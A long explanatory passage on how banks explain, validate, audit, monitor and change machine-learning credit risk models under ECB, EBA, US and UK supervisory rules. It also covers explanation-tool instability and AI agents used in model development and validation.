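Developers check the effect of debt with an averaged curve called a partial dependence plot. The average can hide a group of firms for which the relation is reversed, so developers can also draw an individual conditional expectation plot, which has one curve per borrower. Accumulated local effects plots add up the changes in prediction over short ranges of an input, which keeps the calculation closer to real borrowers.

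In sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input slightly, reruns the model and records how much the prediction changes. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) extends this idea. It creates many slightly altered copies of one borrower's data, obtains the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions. The coefficients of the linear model serve as the explanation.

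### Correlated inputs and the choice of baseline

Highly indebted firms usually have low interest cover, the ratio of profit to interest payments. When explanation software removes interest cover from the calculation, it may substitute another firm's value and so combine heavy debt with high cover. Almost no real firm has both, so the model had few such examples to learn from in training. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) cite earlier research in which an adversary exploited such unrealistic cases to make SHAP and LIME give misleading explanations. A bank that buys a model from a supplier has some reason to consider this risk.

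The software can instead draw the missing values only from firms with similar debt. That avoids the unrealistic firms, but it can assign importance to an input that the model never uses, merely because the input is correlated with one that it does use. Also, if a model contains two nearly identical measures of debt, each may receive about half the contribution and look unimportant.

The baseline matters just as much. Suppose the bank compares the construction firm only with other highly leveraged firms, whose PD is 5%. Leverage contributes nothing, because every firm in the comparison is also highly leveraged, and late payments contribute all 7 points of the rise. Both explanations are correct, but a reviewer cannot interpret either without knowing the comparison group.

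A contribution of zero also doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of models in which the only input that determines a prediction has a SHAP score of zero, while irrelevant inputs have nonzero scores. The same can happen in a simple credit model. Suppose the model gives every subsidiary a PD of 2%, whatever its cash position, and gives independent firms 1% if they have ample cash and 5% if they do not. If the background sample contains equal numbers of all four types, the average PD is 2.5%. For a subsidiary with ample cash, the Shapley value of being a subsidiary is zero and the value of cash is −0.5 percentage points, even though cash makes no difference to any subsidiary's PD. These examples are artificial, and nobody has shown how often such cases occur in real credit models.

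### Unstable and conflicting explanations

Retraining a model can change its explanations while leaving its accuracy almost the same. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The AUC, the measure of how well a model ranks borrowers, stayed between 0.774 and 0.781. They then ranked the 79 inputs of each model by total SHAP contribution. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. In the middle of the list, an input recording the use of revolving credit in one month took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

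Lin and Wang also calculated Kendall's W, which measures overall agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, and obtained 0.9775. A validator who looked only at that figure would miss the instability in the middle of the rankings. The result is reassuring for a manager who wants to know the model's three or four main drivers, though it comes from one dataset. It offers less support to an officer who relies on the tenth or twentieth driver to justify a decision.

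Explanations can also vary between runs of the explanation software because it samples at random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a neural network that predicted with high confidence that an applicant in German Credit, a small public dataset, was a bad risk. The factors that SHAP highlighted differed substantially from one run to the next. The study found that, in general, retraining caused a larger share of the disagreement on small datasets, and the explanation software caused a larger share on large ones. A bank can fix the random seed, which makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate. Larger samples reduce the sampling error, and exact calculation removes it where the model is a single set of trees.

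Different techniques can give different explanations of the same model. Researchers call this the disagreement problem, after *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Pratama and Tseng tested SHAP and LIME on a model trained on a public set of 32,581 consumer loan applications. The two techniques shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them differently. The rank correlation was 0.43, which could have arisen by chance with so few features (p = 0.18). *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared only six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods on the German Credit dataset.

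Pratama and Tseng also report that the contribution from income was positive for about half of applicants and negative for the rest. A sound model would produce this split if higher income lowers risk, because applicants with above-average income should then have a negative contribution and the others a positive one.

One proposed remedy, used in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to penalise disagreement between explanation techniques while training the model. Agreement makes an explanation easier to defend, but two techniques can agree and both be wrong, especially if they rely on the same unrealistic borrowers.

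Banks may want to use a language model to turn the contributions into prose for officers. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a model of 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. In one case they checked, it described three factors as raising the risk when the contributions showed them lowering it. A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. Software can easily check the direction of each factor against the original numbers, so a bank has little excuse for omitting this check.

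### What the ECB expects of the tools

The ECB expects an explanation to be at least "robust, accurate and actionable". An explanation is actionable if its recipient could act on it, for instance by overriding the rating, and the ECB expects officers to consider such explanations before overriding a rating. Its guide prescribes no technique and sets no numerical threshold for robustness. A bank could set its own test, for example by recalculating each explanation in a sample 50 times with different background borrowers and requiring the same three main drivers in at least 45 of the 50 runs.

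Each bank has to decide how much explanation each group needs based on how that group uses the model. A validator may need the full set of curves and the results of repeated runs. A board member may need the main drivers and a plain warning about where the model is weak. An officer with twenty files to review needs a few drivers for each borrower, the comparison group used to calculate them, and the values the model actually used. The ECB also expects every group to know how complex the model is, so that a simple chart does not give them false confidence.

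Banks must document the techniques they use and their weaknesses. The ECB stresses this for tools that are themselves models, such as LIME, because the tool's errors add to those of the credit model. The validation function should review the tools at least once a year and assess whether they are still appropriate. It should also use them to find out when the credit model works badly and why its performance has declined.

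After its workshops with 13 banks, the ECB reported that the banks used explainability tools but had no uniform understanding of explainability. The ECB kept its expectations on machine learning in the June 2026 edition of its guide to internal models, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026).

### Could rigorous testing replace explanation?

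Because these explanations are so fragile, a bank might do better to focus on testing the model's results. The white paper *Applying model risk management guidance to artificial intelligence/ machine learning-based risk models* recommends putting robust, continuing tests ahead of explainability, and argues that machine-learning models are not inherently riskier than conventional ones.

The case for judging a model by outcomes rather than explanations is strongest for a large consumer portfolio. Suppose a bank assigns a PD of 0.5% to a grade containing 100,000 card customers. It expects 500 defaults in a year. If the true PD is 1%, it will see about 1,000 and know that its estimate is wrong, even if no one can explain a single rating. Explanations offer no such direct check, and a plausible one can make a bad model look sound. Requiring intuitive results could also exclude a more accurate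 model. Dutch supervisors, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, accept that a model can produce unintuitive results and still estimate credit exposure better than a traditional model.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use a complex model that falls slightly short of explainability standards if it performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight and automatic mechanisms that stop the model in extreme conditions. They are more cautious about regulatory capital, and suggest allowing such models only for certain exposures or applying a stricter output floor.

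Perhaps few models meet the performance condition. Pratama and Tseng combined four boosted models with a neural network and raised the AUC by 0.014 over the best single model, to 0.954. At the cut-off they chose for lending decisions, the combination identified only six more of the 1,422 defaulters than a random forest did. A capital model uses the whole ranking, so it might gain more from the combination, but the bank would still have to explain five models instead of one.

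Testing also works poorly where defaults are rare. If a grade contains 200 companies and has a PD of 0.5%, the bank expects one default a year. If the true PD is 1%, the bank will still see one default or none in about 40% of years, assuming the companies default independently. Several years may pass before the test reveals the error, and the bank will hold too little capital in the meantime.

Tests can establish that a group of borrowers defaults at about the predicted rate, but even a perfect result would not help an officer assess one borrower. For example, an officer who wants to downgrade a company because it has lost its biggest customer must avoid counting the loss twice. If an explanation shows that falling receipts already add 4 points to the company's PD, the rating probably reflects the loss. If they add nothing, the officer has a reason to look further, although the model may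 still have taken the loss into account.

EU law also requires more than good test results. As the ECB points out, Article 171 of the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) requires documentation that lets third parties understand why an exposure was assigned to its grade, and Article 179 requires estimates to be plausible and intuitive.

A bank can therefore rely most on testing in consumer portfolios, where defaults are plentiful and officers seldom need to judge individual cases. Portfolios of large companies have too few defaults for powerful tests, and officers depend more on knowing the reasons for a rating. An interpretable model is usually safer for these portfolios unless the bank can show that a complex one predicts clearly better.

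## Independent validation and internal audit

Validators must be people who did not build the model. They test it to decide whether the bank should rely on it, whereas developers test it to improve it. The ECB uses "validation" to cover all the work that shows whether ratings separate risky borrowers from safe ones well enough, and whether the estimates of PD, LGD and EAD are sound.

Validators use many of the same statistics as other staff. A developer calculates the AUC to see which of two versions of a model ranks borrowers better. The credit risk control unit (CRCU) recalculates it while the model is in use and repairs the model if the figure drops too far. A validator calculates it from separately extracted data and judges whether the figure is good enough. An internal auditor checks that the validator did this properly and that someone acted on the result.

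The ECB expects validators to have their own access to the bank's databases and to run most of their tests without help from the credit risk control unit (CRCU). In the yearly validation, validators may use the CRCU's work on input data, on overrides, and on whether the development data resemble the bank's current borrowers. For rating systems that the bank classes as non-material, they may also use the CRCU's back-tests, which compare predicted default rates with actual ones.

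Besides the initial and yearly validations, the ECB expects a full validation of material rating systems, with more tests, at least every three years. A machine-learning model may need more frequent tests so that a serious defect does not go unnoticed for long.

### Why developers should not check their own work

A bank that lowers its risk estimates needs less capital. If a portfolio has €20 billion of risk-weighted assets and one modelling choice reduces them by 10%, the bank frees €160 million of capital at a capital ratio of 8%. The developers work for managers who would welcome that saving. Many of the developers' decisions, such as how to treat missing accounts or which years to leave out, have more than one defensible answer, so the estimates can end up too low even if nobody cheats.

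*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, 2016) uses data on individual loans in Germany to compare loans under the IRB approach with loans under the standardised approach at the same bank. The comparison was possible because German banks began using internal models for capital in 2007 and moved their portfolios over in stages, so for several years a bank could have loans under both approaches.

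Actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the IRB approach had lower risk weights than other loans, yet they defaulted more often and caused larger losses. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests the banks knew about the extra risk. The version published in 2022 also reports that banks with more to gain underreported risk more. For the €1 million loan in the first example, estimating a PD of 1% instead of the true 2% would leave the bank with about a fifth less capital than required.

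The financial crisis may explain part of the gap, because a PD should match the long-run average default rate, and defaults exceed that average in a bad year. The crisis does not easily explain why loans under the IRB approach did worse than the same banks' other loans, or why they had higher interest rates.

The German figures are a poor measure of the error in today's models because supervisors have tightened the models since then. The ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks in its Targeted Review of Internal Models, and reported in 2021 that the review had raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it covered. The ECB's guide to internal models began as the guide for that review.

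They are still good evidence about incentives. The German banks already had to validate their models, but this did not close the gap. The ECB's later corrections also suggest that validators at many banks missed serious weaknesses or failed to get them fixed. Independent validation inside the bank is useful, but the evidence does not support relying on it without a supervisor.

### Separating validators from developers

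The ECB accepts three ways of organising the separation.

| Arrangement | Who may use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two units reporting to different senior managers | Any bank; the ECB expects it of large and complex ones | Validators may know less about how the model came about |
| Two units reporting to the same senior manager, separate at every level below | Other banks, under extra conditions | One manager settles disputes between two of their own units |
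| Separate staff within one unit | Small legal entities that are not systemically important, under extra conditions | Validators judge the work of close colleagues |

A systemically important bank is one whose failure could seriously damage the financial system. The extra conditions are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022), which sets out how supervisors assess compliance with the IRB approach. The ECB wants internal audit to check regularly that banks using either of the weaker arrangements meet those conditions.

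A bank that uses machine learning extensively may need a stronger arrangement for independent validation than its size would suggest. In a small risk department, perhaps four people understand boosted trees. If two build the model and two validate it, the validators may share the developers' habits because all four learned the technique together.

### Testing a boosted-tree model

If a bank wants to replace a logistic regression for small firms with boosted trees, the validators first rebuild the new model from its documentation, the stored seeds and the original data. They also check that the code in the bank's live system gives the same ratings as the documented model. If they cannot reproduce the model, their other tests may not apply to the one the bank will use.

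They then review the data, asking which firms the developers excluded and why, and whether the records contain every default. They should also find out when each input became available. Suppose one input is a code that the collections team enters when a firm is about to default. The code will predict default very well in the historical data, including data the model never trained on, but it will be blank when the bank rates a new customer. Tests of predictive power will not reveal this error, known as leakage, so someone has to trace the input back to the people who enter it.

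**Performance on new data.** An out-of-sample test uses borrowers whom the developers did not use to train the model or set its hyperparameters. An out-of-time test uses a different period, usually a later one. The ECB expects validators to pay particular attention to both because machine-learning models overfit so easily. The AUCs might look like this:

| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
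|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Other firms, same years | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Firms in the two following years | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The fall from 0.91 to 0.82 shows how much the training result overstated the model's performance, though 0.82 would still be a clear improvement on the regression. The last row is more worrying because most of that advantage has gone. The trees may have learned patterns specific to particular years. The bank will use the model on future borrowers, so the validators should give the last row the most weight.

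The validators test how sensitive the model is to arbitrary choices by retraining it with, say, 100 different random seeds and with slightly different hyperparameters, such as trees one level deeper or shallower. The AUC may hardly move, as Lin and Wang found, but individual ratings can be less stable, so the validators also count how many firms change grade. If a firm falls in the 1% grade in 60 versions and the 2% grade in the other 40, its capital requirement depends partly on chance.

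The developers can also use the seeds to lower the capital requirement. Suppose the 100 versions produce risk-weighted assets of between €19.4 billion and €20.6 billion, and the developers submitted the one with the lowest figure. They may have picked it innocently, but the validators should ask for a version near the middle or an average of several.

Validators commonly check whether the development data represent the bank's current borrowers by comparing the two groups one characteristic at a time, such as industry or size. Boosted trees also rely on combinations of characteristics, which can become more or less common even when each characteristic is as common as before. For example, a bank may have as many young firms and as many construction firms as before, but far more young construction firms. Validators can check for such changes by training a second model to distinguish the development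 data from the current portfolio. If it does no better than guessing, the two groups are similar on the characteristics tested. If it does well, validators can examine which combinations it uses to tell them apart.

The lending standards behind the data may also have changed, so the ECB expects validators to compare lending policies, the definition of default and economic conditions, as well as the borrowers.

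**Calibration.** A model can rank companies correctly and still give every grade a PD that is too low. Suppose a grade contains 2,000 companies with a PD of 1%, and 31 default in a year instead of the expected 20. If companies defaulted independently, 31 or more defaults would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, and the validators would conclude that the PD was too low. But defaults rise together in a recession, and with the asset correlation of 0.193 from the first example, a default rate this high would occur in roughly one year in five.

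The choice of test can decide the result. A test that ignores the correlation between defaults will lead validators to reject sound models after a bad year, but if they allow for it, they will often miss a PD that is too low. Comparing several years of defaults helps. The ECB expects statistical tests to be methodologically appropriate and sufficiently conservative. It also expects banks to set thresholds in advance for back-tests, ranking power, stability and overrides, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Banks must investigate any result beyond a threshold.

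When there are few defaults, the ECB puts more weight on comparisons with suitable external data. According to the consultancy iason, data scarcity is one of the specific challenges covered in the EBA's 2023 validation handbook. The ECB uses the handbook to interpret the legal requirements.

### Whether the gain justifies the complexity

The validators also have to assess whether the model needs to be as complex as it is. They can build a simpler challenger to test this, for example a regression with the eight most important drivers and one or two combinations found in the trees. The old regression is often too weak a comparison because the bank may not have improved it for years. If the new challenger also reaches 0.78 in the later years, the trees add no ranking power.

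Two models are hard to compare when the test sample contains few defaults. With 60 defaults, the standard error of an AUC of 0.80 is about 0.035. Models tested on the same firms make many of the same mistakes, so the difference between their AUCs can be estimated more precisely. Its standard error could still be around 0.015, so a gain of 0.02 might be luck. With 3,000 defaults, the standard error of the difference would be nearer 0.002, and the same gain would be convincing.

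A real gain may be too small to justify the complexity, and the ECB sets no minimum. Validators can at least ask the developers to name the expected benefit before the test. They will then notice if the bank promised better ranking, found none and switched to citing faster decisions.

Some banks have validators review each step as the developers finish it, which catches errors while they are easy to fix. The ECB warns that these reviews may not be enough. Validators who have already accepted the sample and the risk drivers may find it awkward to reject the whole model, and several tolerable weaknesses can add up to a poor model. Validators must therefore give an overall conclusion on the finished model.

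### Who can stop a model

Article 189 of the CRR requires both senior management and the management body (or a committee it designates) to approve a model, so either can refuse it. If members of both sit on the same committee, the ECB expects senior management to approve the proposal before presenting it, so that the two decisions stay separate.

Validators have no formal veto, but their findings can hold up an application to the ECB. One material deficiency that the bank has not fully fixed is enough, and so is a material number of smaller ones. A bank that wants to apply this year therefore has a reason to press its validators to call a deficiency "non-material". The bank should define "material" and "non-material" before anyone knows which model the definitions will affect.

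The developers may dispute a finding, for example by arguing that the drop in the later years reflects an unusual economy. The ECB expects a committee or similar body to decide what the bank will do, who will do it and by when, with senior people from both the CRCU and the validation function taking part. For material rating systems, senior management should be directly involved, for instance by chairing the committee. If the validators, the CRCU and the business units still disagree, they should be able to take the dispute to the management body.

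Access to the management body matters most where validators and model developers report to the same senior manager, who may have promised the board the capital saving. Validators can then raise their concerns with people who did not make that promise. Board members still need to understand the dispute, and a disagreement about out-of-time performance is hard to explain in a ten-minute agenda item.

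### What internal audit adds

Auditors examine whether the controls work, including validation itself, but need not repeat the validators' tests. An auditor might select five findings from last year's validation report and check whether the CRCU fixed each defect or only extended the deadline. The auditor might also read earlier drafts of the report to see whether the validators downgraded a finding from "material" to "non-material" after meeting with the developers.

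Article 191 of the CRR requires a review of the rating systems at least once a year. The ECB accepts a yearly risk assessment of all aspects of the rating systems, followed by detailed audits, or "deep dives", where the assessment shows they are needed. Areas with no sign of higher risk need a deep dive at least every three years. Auditors may take the validators' analysis into account but must form their own opinion on each area, including data quality, model use, the calculation of capital and the independence of the validators.

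Machine learning can shorten the three-year interval. The ECB typically expects banks to treat highly complex or self-adapting models as higher risk and to include a deep dive of them in the annual audit plan. It also recommends extra audits if new weaknesses or unexpected events come to light. For a boosted-tree model, a deep dive could cover how many versions the developers tried, who chose the final one, whether the validators could rebuild it, and whether credit officers understand what it can and cannot do.

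Auditors are more independent of the model than validators because they report directly to the management body and have no part in running the model, but they usually know less about it. An auditor who checks only that a validation report exists, has the right signatures and covers every required test could approve a report even if every test in it was too weak. The ECB therefore expects auditors to know enough about machine learning and to consider whether their usual audit techniques suit these models.

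### Validators who cannot challenge

A bank can fully separate validation from model development and still get poor validation. The best modellers may prefer to build models, and validators may have only a few weeks to examine work that took a year. Validators who do not understand the technique are likely to ask for more documents without challenging the main assumptions. Oversight of AI was still unfinished at the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops, which makes this concern realistic.

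The usual way to strengthen validation is to hire more skilled staff, and the ECB expects validators to have suitable experience and resources. A bank can also move developers into validation, as long as they do not assess models they helped to build. It can hire outside specialists too, but it still needs staff who can judge their work.

Banks could measure how well their validators find defects by giving them a model with planted ones, such as an input that leaks the outcome, a sample that omits the worst year and a hyperparameter chosen on the test data. If the validators find only the missing year, the bank knows to train them to detect the other two. The test would cost little compared with the capital that depends on their work.

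A validator's standing is harder to fix because it depends on what happens to people who object. A validator who delays a model that would free €160 million sets back a powerful colleague. Separate reporting lines help, but the validator may hope for a job in that colleague's department. Pay and promotion therefore matter as much as reporting lines. American and British regulators treat pay and promotion differently.

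### "Effective challenge" in the United States and the United Kingdom

US regulators have long used the term "effective challenge" for the scrutiny that validators and other critics should give a model. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers many kinds of models besides those that set capital.

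The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and bring about appropriate changes. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence to get changes made. By this definition, a validator whose report is ignored has not provided effective challenge, even if the report is excellent.

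The US agencies let each bank decide how to organise validation, because they hold that its quality depends on its rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure". They mention conflicts of interest between development and validation groups, but do not call for separate reporting lines. A bank generally validates a model before first use, but may use it earlier if the need is urgent, provided it tells users about the limitations and applies controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

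SS1/23, the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use internal models for capital. It expects these banks to show that validators are independent by giving them separate reporting lines from developers and model owners. Validators should have no stake in whether the bank approves a model. They need the standing and incentives to report problems promptly, and access to the board or its committees. Internal audit should verify that they have all three. A named senior manager is responsible for ensuring effective challenge across the bank.

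| | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting lines | Not specified | Expected for banks with permission to use internal models |
| Access to the board | Not specified; challengers need standing and influence | Expected for validators |
| Validators' incentives | Conflicts of interest to be considered when assigning roles | Validators should have incentives to report problems |
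| Role of audit | Evaluate whether practices are rigorous and effective | The same, and verify validators' skills, standing and incentives |
| Consequence of falling short | No supervisory criticism for that alone | Self-assessment and a plan to fix shortcomings |

The American approach avoids rewarding a bank for its organisational structure alone. But rigour is harder to observe than a reporting line, and SR 26-2 expressly sets no enforceable standards. The agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor model risk management. Given the German evidence on incentives, the British approach seems safer for capital models, at least as a minimum.

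Meeting the expectations in SS1/23 is not a condition for approval of an internal model. The Prudential Regulation Authority added a sentence saying so in April 2026, shown in its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026). A bank that gets its first permission has another 12 months to meet the expectations.

The EU sets more of its requirements in binding law. The CRR requires validation, management approval and regular audit. Much of the detail comes from the ECB's guide, but *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026) reports that the ECB has expressly described its supervisory expectations as non-binding. A bank may therefore depart from the guide as long as it complies with the CRR.

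### AI agents as developers and validators

AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps. In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025) built one team of agents to develop models and another to review them. The first team explored the data, prepared the inputs, trained and tuned a model and wrote the documentation. The second checked the documentation, rebuilt the model and assessed its design and results. People could intervene in the process. The examples included card fraud, card approval and portfolio credit risk.

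These demonstrations used example datasets, so they do not show how agents would perform on a bank's capital model, but they cover much of the routine work in validation. An agent that can rebuild a model from its documents can also retrain it with 100 seeds or build a simpler challenger, which a small validation team may not have time to do.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because these systems are new and changing quickly. It should still cover a boosted-tree model that an agent has built, since the model is neither generative nor agentic. It does not cover the agent, and the Federal Reserve leaves the bank to determine suitable controls for it. The ECB expects validation policies to account for machine learning used in validation as well as in the model, but its independence rules concern staff, units and reporting lines.

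Those rules do not address errors that two agents share. If a bank uses the same language model to build and validate a credit risk model, both agents may overlook the same leaked input even though they work for different departments. Using a different language model for validation may reduce the problem, and the bank could measure the reduction by planting defects.

Agents can also try far more versions of a model than a human team. Suppose an agent tests 500 equally good specifications on the same sample, and their AUCs differ only through independent chance errors with a standard deviation of 0.005. The highest AUC will be about 0.015 too high. Human validators should therefore keep a sample that the agent never sees and require a log of every specification it tried, including the failures.

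People also must settle questions that more computing does not answer, such as whether a regional office recorded defaults consistently or whether a small gain justifies a model that credit officers cannot follow. They must decide whether a defect is material and defend that decision to a manager who wants the model approved. An agent can draft the finding, but under the CRR the bank's managers still have to understand and approve the model.

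## Monitoring, retraining and approval of model changes

Managers approve one version of a rating model, fitted to borrowers from past years. As borrowers and the economy change, the bank has to decide whether to change the model too, and any change creates a version that nobody has yet approved.

### Drift and the responses to it

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time. It can occur because the mix of borrowers changes, for example when a bank that used to lend to shops starts lending to builders. The relation between the inputs and default may also change. After a jump in energy prices, a bakery is more likely to fail than one with the same accounts was a year earlier. Or all borrowers may become riskier together, so that the model still ranks them well but every probability of default (PD) it estimates is too low.

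If only the level of risk has changed, the bank can recalibrate by estimating a new PD for each grade without changing the ranking. Retraining fits the same type of model to newer data, which also changes the ranking. Redevelopment changes the model's design, such as its type or the data it learns from.

An EU regulation from 2014 sets out how banks must classify model changes. One of its recitals excludes the "on-going alignment" of a model to its data, which left banks unsure whether they had to report a recalibration. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would remove this uncertainty.

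| Action | What changes | Treatment in the EBA's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a borrower again from new accounts | The borrower's inputs | Not a model change |
| Recalibration | The PD of each grade | A change, even if new data are the only reason for it |
| Retraining | The fitted parameters, and with them the ranking | A change; its category depends on the data added and the effect on grades and capital |
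| Redevelopment | The design | A change that needs permission if it is fundamental |

Some banks and trade bodies asked for lighter treatment of routine recalibrations and warned that the recital might deter the use of machine learning. The EBA replied that every update of a capital model must follow the rules on model changes. In its view, credit risk, unlike market risk, is not supposed to change often, so a model's parameters should generally stay stable. A bank that updates a machine-learning model frequently should analyse why. A break in the economy or in the bank's own processes might justify frequent updates.

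The definition of PD supports the EBA's position. A PD covers twelve months, so if a bank rates a borrower in March, it does not know until the following March whether the borrower will default within the year. A model trained on ratings less than a year old would treat many borrowers as safe only because they had not defaulted yet.

### Performance triggers

A trigger is a threshold, set in advance, at which someone has to investigate. Triggers based on defaults are slow, and in small portfolios they are also unreliable. Suppose a bank investigates whenever the AUC, a measure of ranking power, falls 0.02 below its approved level of 0.80. With 60 defaults a year, chance alone would lead to an investigation in more than a quarter of years, even if the model had not deteriorated. With 3,000 defaults a year, this would almost never happen.

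Triggers based on the borrowers themselves work at once. A common one is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of borrowers in grade i when the bank approved the model, and aᵢ is the share now. If the shares in a three-grade model move from 30%, 50% and 20% to 20%, 50% and 30%, the index is about 0.08. Practitioners often treat values below 0.1 as a small shift and values above 0.25 as a large one, so this shift would count as small even though the riskiest grade has grown by half. A sound model should move borrowers into worse grades in a recession, so a high value does not prove that the model is wrong. An analyst has to find out what caused the shift.

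Explanation tools can help with monitoring because they may show that a risk driver's contribution has changed before any defaults appear. Singh and colleagues report that most of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used such tools to monitor performance, and that some displayed their models' behaviour on central dashboards.

### Dynamic models

The ECB calls a model dynamic if it can adapt, recalibrate or otherwise change by itself in response to new inputs. Suppose the management body approves such a model in January and the model updates itself every month. By December the bank is using the twelfth version, but the validators' report and the credit officers' training cover only the first. Although everyone has done their job, nobody has examined the version that now sets the bank's capital.

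None of the 13 workshop banks let models keep learning after deployment, because they wanted them to stay stable and auditable. The finding covers credit scoring and fraud detection, where the rules on capital models do not necessarily apply.

The ECB does not forbid banks from using dynamic models to calculate capital requirements, but it expects a bank that uses one to justify the choice and analyse how each update affects the outputs. The bank should also assess whether updates could change the model's logic in unexpected ways, and how that would affect its lending decisions.

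As the most important control, the bank's monitoring must stop the model from automatically implementing any material change, or any smaller change that requires advance notification. The software may produce a new version, but a person has to classify it before the bank uses it.

The EBA's draft would make this block apply to most retraining. It requires two months' notice before a bank changes the weights of its risk drivers, or re-estimates a model on data that go beyond the yearly addition of the latest observations. Retraining boosted trees nearly always changes the weights, and quarterly retraining goes beyond the yearly addition. A bank in doubt must choose the stricter category. On this reading, a capital model could hardly update itself. The bank could still retrain a challenger model as often as it liked, and apply to replace the official model once the challenger had proved clearly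 better.

### Four small updates

EU rules prohibit banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. With machine learning, this can happen unintentionally, and the ECB expects banks' monitoring to detect when a series of automatic changes has added up to a material one.

Suppose a bank has lent €1 million to each of 10,000 companies on the terms used in the first example. Half are in a grade with a PD of 1% and a risk weight of 82%, and half in a grade with a PD of 2% and a risk weight of 102%. Under the bank's policy, a change is material if it moves more than 12% of borrowers to another grade. The bank retrains the model every quarter, and each retraining moves another 500 companies from the riskier grade to the safer one.

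| Update | Companies that change grade in this update | Companies in a different grade than under the approved version | Fall in risk-weighted assets since approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Second | 5% | 10% | 2.2% |
| Third | 5% | 15% | 3.3% |
| Fourth | 5% | 20% | 4.3% |

An analyst who compares each version with the previous one sees four harmless updates, but comparing each with the approved version would lead the analyst to stop the third update and apply for permission. By the end of the year, the bank needs €32 million less capital at a ratio of 8%.

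A check on capital alone would not have caught these rating changes, because even the total fall is below the EBA's thresholds for prior notice. If half of the re-rated companies had moved up and half down, capital would not have changed, although a fifth of the ratings would be different.

A series of larger updates can also exceed the capital thresholds without any single update reaching them. An update that lowers a rating system's risk-weighted assets by 4.5% stays below the 5% at which the draft requires prior notice. Four such updates in succession lower them by a total of 16.8%, which is above the 15% at which the bank needs permission.

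The draft makes an exception to the ban on splitting changes. A bank may test each stage of a change against the thresholds separately if it introduces the change over more than a year and doing so in stages is more effective and efficient. It must notify the supervisor of its plan, so the supervisor can at least add up the effects of the stages.

### Keeping versions and going back

A bank must keep the approved version of a model to compare a new version with it. The ECB considers it best practice for the bank's IT systems to track model versions and let staff replicate and verify the model's decisions. For each rating, the bank would then need to know which version produced it, which inputs that version used, and who released that version.

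With these records, the bank can also return to an earlier version. Suppose a new version starts rating hundreds of sound companies as likely to default because a supplier has changed the format of a data feed. If the bank has kept the old model, its software and its data preparation, the bank can restore them within hours.

Returning to an earlier model version may take longer legally than technically. Once a supervisor has permitted a material change, the new version replaces the old one in capital calculations from the date specified in the permission. Since every update counts as a change, a return to the old version probably does too, and the bank would have to classify it accordingly. A bank would do well to discuss a fallback version with its supervisor before it needs one. The fallback also needs monitoring, because it continues to drift while out of use. Restoring it does not reverse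 the bank's lending decisions in the meantime.

### Which changes need permission

The EBA's draft keeps the three categories of the 2014 regulation but puts far fewer changes in the top one. The draft's capital thresholds for changes to a rating system count only decreases in risk-weighted assets. Extending a rating system to new exposures also needs permission if those exposures add 15% or more to the system's risk-weighted assets.

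| Category | Fall in credit risk-weighted assets | Examples of other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | 1.5% of the whole group's total, or 15% of the rating system's | A switch to a much more complex type of model; a fundamental shift in the ranking or in the spread across grades |
| Notice at least two months before use | 5% of the rating system's | New or reweighted risk drivers; new rules for overrides; more lenient validation tests |
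| Notice afterwards, at least once a year | Less than 5% of the rating system's | Recalibration that only adds the latest year; stricter validation tests |

A first move to machine learning needs permission under both the old rules and the draft. The ECB's guide already states that a switch from a largely traditional approach to one mostly based on machine learning should normally count as material. The EBA distinguishes simple linear models, simple non-linear models, and more complex models such as random forests and neural networks. A bank that moves between these types would need permission whatever the effect on capital. A move from a random forest to a neural network stays within the complex type, so it would need permission only if the grades or the capital changed enough.

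The draft lets each bank define its own measure and threshold for a fundamental shift in grades, so the bank largely decides how much the grades may change. A bank that set the limit in the earlier example at 25% instead of 12% could make all four updates without permission. Validators or other independent reviewers must check how the bank has classified each change, and the bank must report any effect on the ranking and the grades to the supervisor. The supervisor can therefore identify a generous threshold, but only by reviewing what the bank submits.

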